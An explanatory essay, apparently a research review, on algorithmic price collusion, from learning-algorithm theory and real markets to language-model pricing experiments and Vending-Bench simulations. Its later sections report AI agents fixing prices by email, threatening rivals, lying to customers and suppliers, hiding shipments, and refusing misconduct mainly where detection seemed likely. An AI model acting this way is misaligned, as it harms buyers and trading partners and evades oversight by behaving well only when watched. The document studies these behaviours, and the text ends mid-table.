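Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. A buyer will pay up to $10 for it and buys from the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose the second seller flips a coin each morning and charges $10 for heads and $4 for tails. If the first seller charges $3.99, it sells every day and earns $3.99 a day. If it charges $9.99, it sells only on heads but earns about $5 a day on average. A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge $9.99. The buyer then pays $9.99 on half of the days and $4 on the rest,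 or about $7 on average.

The coin-flipping seller earns $2 a day. It could earn more on any one day by charging $9.98, but if it did so regularly, the first seller's algorithm would learn to go lower, and both would soon be selling near cost. The coin-flipping seller profits because it chose its prices with that learning in mind. Numerical results suggest that with a better mix of prices than a coin flip between two, the price would be at least 74% of the monopoly price.

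Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices end up above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm, as long as the other earns at least what it would by choosing prices at random. Both sellers get a substantial share of monopoly revenue, so neither has much reason to switch. But when both use common no-regret methods that respond to the average of their rival's past prices, the price falls to the competitive level. Examining the algorithm alone would therefore reveal nothing wrong, because the same algorithm can be part of a competitive market or a nearly monopolised one.

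### Rules that people write

Most online sellers use much simpler software, which follows rules they enter in a form, such as "if a competitor is cheaper, go one cent below". Such rules can go badly wrong when two sellers' programs react to each other's prices. Brown and MacKay describe an Amazon seller that priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round of repricing raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

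In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied how the design of the form sellers use to write pricing rules affects prices. They analysed data from 966 people, paired as rival sellers, who wrote rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Each pair's rules competed for 50 rounds, taking turns to change a price between 2 and 10, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each round. Participants played five games and could revise their rules between games. They earned more money when their rules made more profit.

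Some people got only the dashboard. Others also saw a vendor-style warning about price wars, could ask a chatbot for advice, or could pick a ready-made rule from a menu. A final group saw the warning and a button that filled in a rule to start at 10 and then match the other seller's price. Their dashboard displayed a message that both sellers would earn more if both used this rule.

| What participants had | Average price | Average price against sellers with only the dashboard |
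|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Warning | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and menu | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and one-click rule | 5.28 | 3.86 |

The lowest possible price, 2, was also the competitive price. The warning alone raised prices by 20%, and the one-click rule raised them by more than half. The neutral chatbot made no clear difference. People who saw the warning started from higher prices and undercut each other less. With the one-click option, 40% of rules were price-matching rules, compared with 8% among people who had only the dashboard.

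The last column comes from replaying everyone's first set of rules against people who had seen no warning and no ready-made rule. Prices were still higher, so a vendor can have an effect by reaching only one of the two sellers. Hillenbrand and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so they can be confident that the dashboard's design caused the differences, but less sure how large the effect would be in real shops. The participants were not professional sellers, each market had only two sellers, and the buyer bought one unit whatever the price, so high prices never reduced total sales.

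### AI traders

Traders on a stock exchange collude by limiting how much they trade on what they know. Suppose several speculators have good information that a share is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy, but every purchase pushes the price up and reduces the profit on the next one. If they compete, they buy heavily and the price soon reflects what they know, but if they all buy a little at a time, the price adjusts less and they make more money at other traders' expense.

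Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning speculators in a simulated market learned to hold back in this way without communicating. They did so by two routes, which correspond to the two sides of the argument about pricing algorithms. When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms could tell from the price whether someone had traded too aggressively, and they learned to punish it. When there was a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for that, but an algorithm that tried an aggressive trade and had bad luck tended to give up on such trades for good. The speculators all had this bias, so they all traded cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

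In both cases, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew, which makes prices less informative for everyone who relies on them, including firms deciding whether to invest. This result comes from a model with a few similar learners, so it doesn't establish that trading firms' software behaves the same way.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. Speculators have long targeted such investors by buying first, letting the investors' purchases push the price higher, and selling to them before it falls. This harms the price signal more than holding back does, because it moves the price away from what the speculators know the asset is worth.

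### Petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely disclose what software they use. The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues had detailed records of stations' prices but no list of which stations had adopted the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its price more often or responding faster to its neighbours.

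In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with just two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it and didn't change when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear.

Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would also help a station with no competitors. Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software, so Assad and colleagues also relied on decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. The study's main weakness is that they inferred which stations had adopted the software and couldn't see what it was doing. The delay suggests that the algorithms gradually learned to avoid price wars. But Brown and MacKay note that the two-station result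 would also fit a market in which both sellers had committed to automatic rules without colluding.

A second petrol study isolates the effect of speed better. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied a legal settlement that left one retailer unable to observe and react quickly to its rivals' prices, and found that the resulting difference in speed raised prices. The retailer slowed down because of the settlement, not market conditions, so the difference in speed is more likely to have caused the increase. The finding also suggests that a regulator who slows down one seller's software could raise prices for drivers.

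### Online shops

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest American online sellers of these products. Two sellers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily seller charged 10% more than the fastest seller, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more. The fastest sellers also reacted quickly when a slower one changed its price.

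These differences match the prediction that faster sellers charge less, but they don't prove that speed caused them, because the slow shops might also have had more loyal customers or better delivery. To estimate the effect of the technology, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the data and simulated a market in which all five firms set prices at the same time. Compared with that market, actual prices were 5% higher, profits were 10% higher and buyers' gains were 4% lower. The 5% estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. It measures the effect of unequal speed without collusion.

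On Amazon's marketplace, where many small sellers offer the same items, Musolff found that some use pricing rules that undercut a rival and then return to a higher price. The seller loses a few sales when it raises its price, but the rival then has a chance to raise its price too. In the dashboard experiment, few people invented such a rule, while 30% used one when it was offered as an option. Vendors may therefore be spreading a practice that sellers wouldn't have thought of on their own.

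### Rented flats

Many large American landlords set rents with software from the same few companies, the best known of which is RealPage. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's program had a "governor", which applied a recommended increase in full but replaced a recommended cut with an average of earlier prices. Such a rule would make rents rise quickly and fall slowly even if no landlord knew what the others charged.

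Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared buildings whose managers had adopted pricing software with others in the same cities between 2005 and 2019. Adopters raised rents more in booms, but cut them more in downturns and kept more of their flats occupied. A landlord with better information about demand would do the same, and some of this behaviour benefits tenants.

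They then tested whether rents better fitted a model in which each building maximises its own profit or one in which buildings with the same software maximise their joint profit. The joint model fitted better, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected flats. Nobody can observe what these buildings would have charged without the software, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how readily tenants move between buildings. If tenants are less willing to move than the model assumes, landlords acting alone would have charged higher rents than it predicts, and some of the $25 would come from ordinary market power.

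## Do language-model agents collude in pricing experiments?

Q-learning algorithms usually need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to charge high prices, and those prices tend to fall when the algorithms face an unfamiliar rival. A language model can skip that training because the text it was trained on already covers price wars and profit margins. In most experiments, language-model agents told to maximise long-run profit soon charge well above the Nash price, even when nobody suggests colluding and the agents can't talk to each other. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and its rivals.

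### Two sellers run by GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let OpenAI's GPT-4 set both sellers' prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each unit costs $1 to make, the Nash price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93.

In each round, each seller's agent received a prompt with its cost, up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that the rival was a machine. Each agent wrote out its reasoning, updated two files of notes called "plans" and "insights", and named a price. The notes went into its next prompt, because the model otherwise retains nothing between rounds. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and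 colleagues erased them after every round.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first, which we call the profit prompt, added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 rounds.

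Prices ended up above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked the agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, the agents answered yes all 20 times, so they weren't missing this information.

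A business owner could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition. Asking the model about collusion wouldn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no and called price coordination illegal and unethical.

Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the products differed in quality. When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still priced above the Nash level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

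GPT-4 is an old model, so in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which reasons much better, and set it to reason at length. The agents still did not compete, with an average price of $1.79 and a profit-gain index of about 0.43 over 21 runs.

The same thing can happen among buyers. In another experiment, two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When the agents were told in their prompt that higher bids win more often, they bid close to the full value. When they were told instead that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value, which implies that the winner paid only about 77% of that value. Each prompt was tested in 12 runs.

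### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans to learn why the agents avoided cutting prices. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and agents with the profit prompt wrote more of them.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the original runs to points between rounds 2 and 13, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set the next price. The agents then charged substantially more than in the same round of the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about 4 cents on average. So the plans did affect prices, and the aim of avoiding a price war was one reason prices stayed high.

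An agent that cut its price met only a weak response from its rival. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its own and its rival's price in the previous round. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one agent led the other to cut by about 1 cent in the next round, and eventually by about 2 cents in total if the lower price stayed in place. With the undercutting prompt, the response was even weaker.

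A 2-cent response is too small to deter a seller from cutting its price, although Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. Suppose both sellers charge $1.80. If one permanently cuts its price to $1.70 and the other drifts down to $1.78, the first earns about 6% more. The 2-cent estimate comes mostly from ordinary price movements, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large, deliberate cut. But judging by these numbers, the agents were avoiding a price war that their rivals probably wouldn't have started. At least some of this collusion therefore looks spurious in the sense used for Q-learning, so a competitor willing to cut its price could have profited.

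Telling agents to put less weight on the future didn't lower prices. Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. A seller that discounts the future has less to lose from a price war, but the average price over 12 runs was $1.69, the same as without the addition. The new prompt also made the agents write about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model reason about it more.

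### When agents can talk

The sellers in those experiments could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought stock at the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which is price fixing in the ordinary sense, although no one had asked them to do this.

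When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report the prices, and matching alone proves little because competing sellers of the same good also end up at the same price. To tell competition from collusion, we would need to know whether the agents matched at 10.50 or at 15.

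Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In an experiment where agents built a game, 18 of 30 independently gave their code branch the same name. Sellers that think alike can guess each other's prices without talking. But acting alike can also end cooperation. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

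*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* studied price fixing in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. The agents could send each other private messages. Their only stated goal was to maximise profit.

Sellers running on models from every major developer used messages to each other to fix prices. In one game, a seller running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told the other two to ask 65, 66 and 67 so that all three would get a high price. Other sellers took turns winning the best trade. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated how illegal each agent's conduct looked, from 0 to 10. The share of games with a rating of 7 or more ranged from 19% for a version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. All 13 models date from 2025.

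These percentages probably overstate how common price fixing was. The rater also gave high scores when a buyer and a seller agreed on a price with each other. For example, one seller running on Claude Opus 4 arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. That may break the rules of a sealed auction, but it is a normal way to make a deal in most markets. The prompt may also have encouraged bad behaviour by describing the agents as purely execution algorithms, with risk checks handled by a separate system. These caveats don't easily explain away the messages among sellers.

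### Patience, information and the number of sellers

In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, both sellers ran on the same model and had the same kind of information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. They used the same market and a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ran each condition 10 times. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

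Two patient sellers, whose prompts gave the next round's profit a weight of 0.95, settled at an average price of $1.80, 22% above the Nash price. Two impatient sellers, told to care only about the current round, settled at the Nash price. A patient seller facing an impatient one settled 10% above the Nash price. The impatient seller kept undercutting, and the patient one held its price where the gap between them stayed small.

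Keppo and colleagues tested a more extreme form of impatience than Fish and colleagues did, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that discounting the future made no difference to GPT-4. Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents gave the future no weight, whereas Fish and colleagues told theirs only to prefer earlier profit while still maximising profit over many rounds. A firm that merely wants quick results is closer to Fish and colleagues' agents.

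When one seller could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own results, prices were lower still, at 7% above the Nash level. In a typical run, the seller without its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other tried raising its price to $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

Theory predicts this too, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. In the earlier two-seller market, a price cut gained a firm $126.56 at once and cost it $112.50 in each later round. If its rival notices the cut with probability r, cheating doesn't pay as long as the weight on the next round is at least

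126.56 / (126.56 + 112.5 × r)

The threshold is still 0.53 if the rival always notices, but rises to 0.82 if it notices only a quarter of the time.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, but they compared every price with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price is lower with more sellers, so their figures for those markets understate how far prices rose above it. The table corrects for this using the same demand formula.

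| Sellers | Average price | Lift over $1.47 | Nash price for this many sellers | Lift over that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price of $2.00, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, which Keppo and colleagues count as a failure to collude. But even the lowest of the five prices in the final round averaged 15% above the Nash level.

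When the patient seller faced a Q-learning algorithm, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the lower of the two prices ended only 2% to 8% above the Nash price. The Q-learning algorithm kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually stopped trying to hold a steady price. A difference in size between two language models hardly affected their prices. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle as two large models, but their average price was still 21% above the Nash level.

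The word "fragility" in the title describes these results better than those of the follow-up with GPT-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers averaged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Differences between sellers lowered the price again, to $2.00 when one seller was patient and the other impatient, and to $2.09 when they had unequal data. Both averages were still above the monopoly price.

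The sellers probably gained from the lower prices. If both charged $2.31, so many customers would stop buying that the profit-gain index would be only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 at $2.00. Each condition had only five runs, but the results show why a fall in price doesn't always mean that collusion has broken down.

### Markets with several companies' models

Competing firms will often use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such combinations in a four-seller version of the same market, where the Nash price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. He used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to do as little reasoning as possible. He tested each model in all four seats, each pair of models with two sellers apiece, and all four models together. He ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds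 per run, and counted a run as settled if prices hardly changed in the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers' models | Average price | Profit-gain index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
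| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Four Claude sellers typically agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it. The four GPT sellers had the lowest index, but they weren't competing. Their prices mostly drifted to around $3, and each seller kept its price near the others'. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the lack of competition, even though buyers were worse off than under a monopoly.

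Gemini pushed prices up. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude seller at $2.50. All the models except GPT then cut their prices quickly, but Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing them after about 30 rounds, so prices that started high tended to stay high. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini, the price stuck at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the Nash profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

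DeepSeek did most of the undercutting and got most of the benefit. A seller that keeps its price high loses profit by doing so, and its cheaper rivals get much of the gain. When paired with Gemini, DeepSeek charged an average of $1.79 to Gemini's $1.85, and that six-cent difference gave it an index of 0.87 to Gemini's 0.59. In the six pairings, DeepSeek always earned more than its partner, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT always earned less than its partner. Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek only in the market with all four models. Fish and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale, when the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more than the one with the profit prompt.

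This could continue because the leaders rarely retaliated. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so only 18% of the time. Yet a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have earned about 70% more. Like the GPT-4 sellers, these agents passed up profit, and their high prices depended on no seller trying very hard to capture it.

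Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The most collusive market contained Gemini and Claude, and only the market with all four models was near the competitive price. Lee's comparisons between individual mixed markets and the markets they were made from are fairly uncertain, since most are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The market with Gemini and GPT also gave very different results on two consecutive days, with an average index of 0.05 on one and 0.65 on the other.

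Lee's results are more consistent with those of Keppo and colleagues than they first appear. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by giving sellers different goals or different information, or by pairing a language model with a different kind of algorithm. When they paired a large language model with a small one, prices stayed high. All of Lee's sellers had the same goal and could see the same prices. So whether two firms buy their agents from different AI companies matters less than whether those agents have the same goal and can see each other's prices.

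### When everyone asks the same model

Sellers that use the same model may face a further problem because its developer keeps retraining it. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers who both take pricing advice from one model. The model has an underlying tendency to recommend high prices, and retraining changes that tendency. The model's output fidelity is how closely its actual recommendations follow the tendency.

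A made-up example shows how the two can interact. Suppose two sellers use copies of the same model, which tends to recommend a high price on some days and a low price on others, and both copies tend the same way on any given day. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns $10. If both charge the low price, each earns $6. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns $12 and the other earns nothing. Retraining makes the model more likely to repeat whichever advice earned more on average.

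| Recommendations that follow the day's leaning | Days the model leans high | Average profit from high advice | Average profit from low advice | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 5.80 | 8.52 | Fewer high prices |
| 90% | 10% | 5.00 | 6.66 | Fewer high prices |
| 90% | 50% | 8.20 | 7.08 | More high prices |
| 100% | 50% | 10.00 | 6.00 | More high prices |

When the model follows its leaning only 70% of the time, the sellers often get different advice, and the one told to charge more loses its customers. High prices therefore look like bad advice, and retraining removes them. When the model follows its leaning 90% of the time, the sellers usually get the same advice, so a high price tends to coincide with a high price from the rival. High prices then look like good advice if the model recommended them often enough to begin with, even if neither the sellers nor the AI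 company wants this outcome.

Cao and Hu prove that there is a threshold of this kind. Below it, the model always ends up recommending competitive prices, while above it, the model can settle on either competitive or collusive prices, depending on where it started. The collusive outcome still includes an occasional low price, which would make the sellers' record look innocent. With perfect fidelity, the model becomes fully collusive unless it started out never recommending high prices.

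A firm might raise fidelity for good reasons. For example, it may turn down the randomness in the model's output so that its pricing tool gives the same answer to the same question. Less frequent retraining can also make collusion more likely, because each round draws on more data and a run of unlucky days is then less likely to push the model back towards competition.

This is a theory about how a model could change over time, and nobody has observed such a change. Fish and colleagues' sellers reached high prices even though OpenAI did not train on their queries, so the experiments didn't depend on it. But Lee's results suggest that high fidelity is realistic, since all 220 of his Gemini sellers chose the same opening price.

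### From toy markets to real ones

Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. But none of the experiments shows how such tools affect the prices people pay, and there are good reasons why the effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

The evidence is less varied than one might expect from the number of studies, because Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all used nearly the same artificial market, including the $1 cost. Lee also adapted his instructions from the profit prompt, which had produced the higher prices with GPT-4, so his sellers might have competed harder with different wording. The market has appeared in many economics papers, and language models may have been trained on some of them. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that future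 models will learn to collude from research and court cases about collusion.

In all these markets, no new seller could enter, costs never changed and buyers never haggled. Prices well above cost would normally attract competitors, and any one of them could disrupt an arrangement whose members hardly ever retaliate. Sellers in many industries also can't see what their rivals charge, because they quote prices privately to each customer. Keppo and colleagues' result with unequal data suggests prices would rise less in those industries. The experiments are most informative about markets with a few sellers who post their prices publicly and change them often, such as petrol stations and some online shops.

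Speed is less of an obstacle to collusion for language-model agents than it was for Q-learning. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds, or a month if prices are set daily. A firm could plausibly reach a collusive price before anyone reviewed the agent's performance.

When someone does review it, the firm can switch to another model. It would soon drop an agent that drifted to $3 and lost most of its customers, so the most extreme overpricing in these experiments probably wouldn't last, but collusion near the monopoly price might. In Lee's market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the Gemini sellers had an index of 0.88 and the Claude sellers 0.95. Judging by his other markets, either pair would have earned less if both sellers had switched together to any other model in the study. Lee didn't test what happens when a single firm switches, and that firm might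 do better by undercutting the other three. Still, firms that each choose the agent that earns them the most could end up with a set of agents that keeps prices high, even if none of them was trying to.

More capable agents could push prices down or up. They may start cutting prices when they notice that their rivals don't retaliate, or they may be better at finding a high price that suits all the sellers. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others overestimated how much they would gain by undercutting.

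## What do frontier models do when told only to make money?

The sellers in most of those pricing experiments could do little except set prices. A real shop also haggles with suppliers, answers complaints and can write to its competitors, and it can use any of these to make money at someone else's expense. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a small simulated business with the same opportunities.

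### One machine, one year

The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and it has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses that payment for more than ten days in a row.

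Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and its score is that balance averaged over five or six runs.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade goods, but each has its own score. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a model that charges more than the others soon stops selling.

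### Cartels by email

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played in the Arena in February 2026. According to Claude World, a fan site, it recruited its three rivals into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they agreed, it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It sent rivals to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones secret. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model also told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't.

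Only some of this would be misconduct in an ordinary market. The cartel was explicit collusion and the refund claim was a lie. But charging a desperate competitor a high price is hard bargaining in a thin market, and GPT-5.2 could have refused to pay.

Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign in Opus 4.8 of the lies and power-seeking seen in the earlier models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often. In one game it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against rivals that charged less than the agreed price. Such written threats make a cartel harder to leave. The sellers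 in Lee's pricing experiment, by contrast, rarely retaliated when a rival undercut them.

When Opus 4.8 did turn down a scheme, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that refuses only because someone might report it has little reason to refuse when it thinks nobody will.

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behavior. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That gap is only suggestive, because two models equally prone to form cartels would still show a gap at least this large about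 one time in ten.

Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate with rivals was also more than twice as high.

In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization". It also planned to become a rival's wholesaler, to make the rival depend on it and then dictate the rival's prices. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model refuses acts based on how easily someone could detect them rather than how much harm they do. That is possible, but anyone with access to the inbox could find an email proposing to fix prices.

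Claude Opus 5 went further in the summer, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it first turned down a price-fixing scheme, saying it would violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed one itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol refused and said that Claude should be removed from the test for illegal behaviour, Opus 5 responded with threats and offers of rewards. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Opus 5's proposals included dividing products among the sellers and setting minimum prices. Agents could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automated reply and led to no action.

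Opus 5 also broke 11 of these truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have agreed to some truces, even though it refused in that exchange.

A cartel member that undercuts its partners takes most of their sales until they respond, and its customers pay less. Opus 5 acted in bad faith towards its partners, but buyers would have been worse off with an agent that kept every promise it made to a cartel.

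### No cartels, but plenty of lies

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on three newer models that played four Arena games against each other. None colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Because its rivals didn't form cartels either, the games don't show how it would respond to a competitor that kept pressing it with threats and rewards, as Opus 5 did.

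All three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was looking for a new supplier after its old one closed. It worked out that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product, and it wanted to pay about 0.95 times the benchmark. It then told the new supplier that the old one had charged roughly 0.95 times the benchmark, which is about 79% of the real price. It also said that the old supplier had served it for months, when it had been about three weeks.

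Another of its lies clearly worked. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. A buyer may ask for any price, but here the second supplier gave a discount to match an offer that didn't exist.

xAI's Grok 4.7 tried to talk a wholesaler down from $2.55 to $2.45 for soft drinks, then almost immediately wrote to a different supplier as though the wholesaler were already charging $2.45. It also lied to rivals and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the testers had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

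Refusing to join a cartel and telling the truth while bargaining are therefore separate traits, and the models show every combination of them. Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but the testers found no deception. Opus 5.5 stayed out of cartels but lied about prices. Opus 5 joined cartels and lied, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September, apparently did neither. A firm that checks only whether its agent will fix prices therefore learns very little about whether the agent will lie to a supplier.

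This may be partly due to how the two choices come up. A proposal to fix prices is a single, recognisable decision, and the models could usually name the law or the wrong involved, whereas a false quote is one number in an email full of ordinary haggling. That would fit the earlier grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which models routinely made misleading claims about prices.

Antipov notes that Opus 5 refused to pay refunds but did not directly deceive customers, whereas Opus 4.6 had. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. These models were more honest with customers than Opus 4.6, or at least less openly dishonest, but did not treat them any better.

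### Does misconduct pay?

The table shows each model's average final balance in the solo test and what the testers reported about its conduct in either version.

| Model | Solo balance | Lies to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
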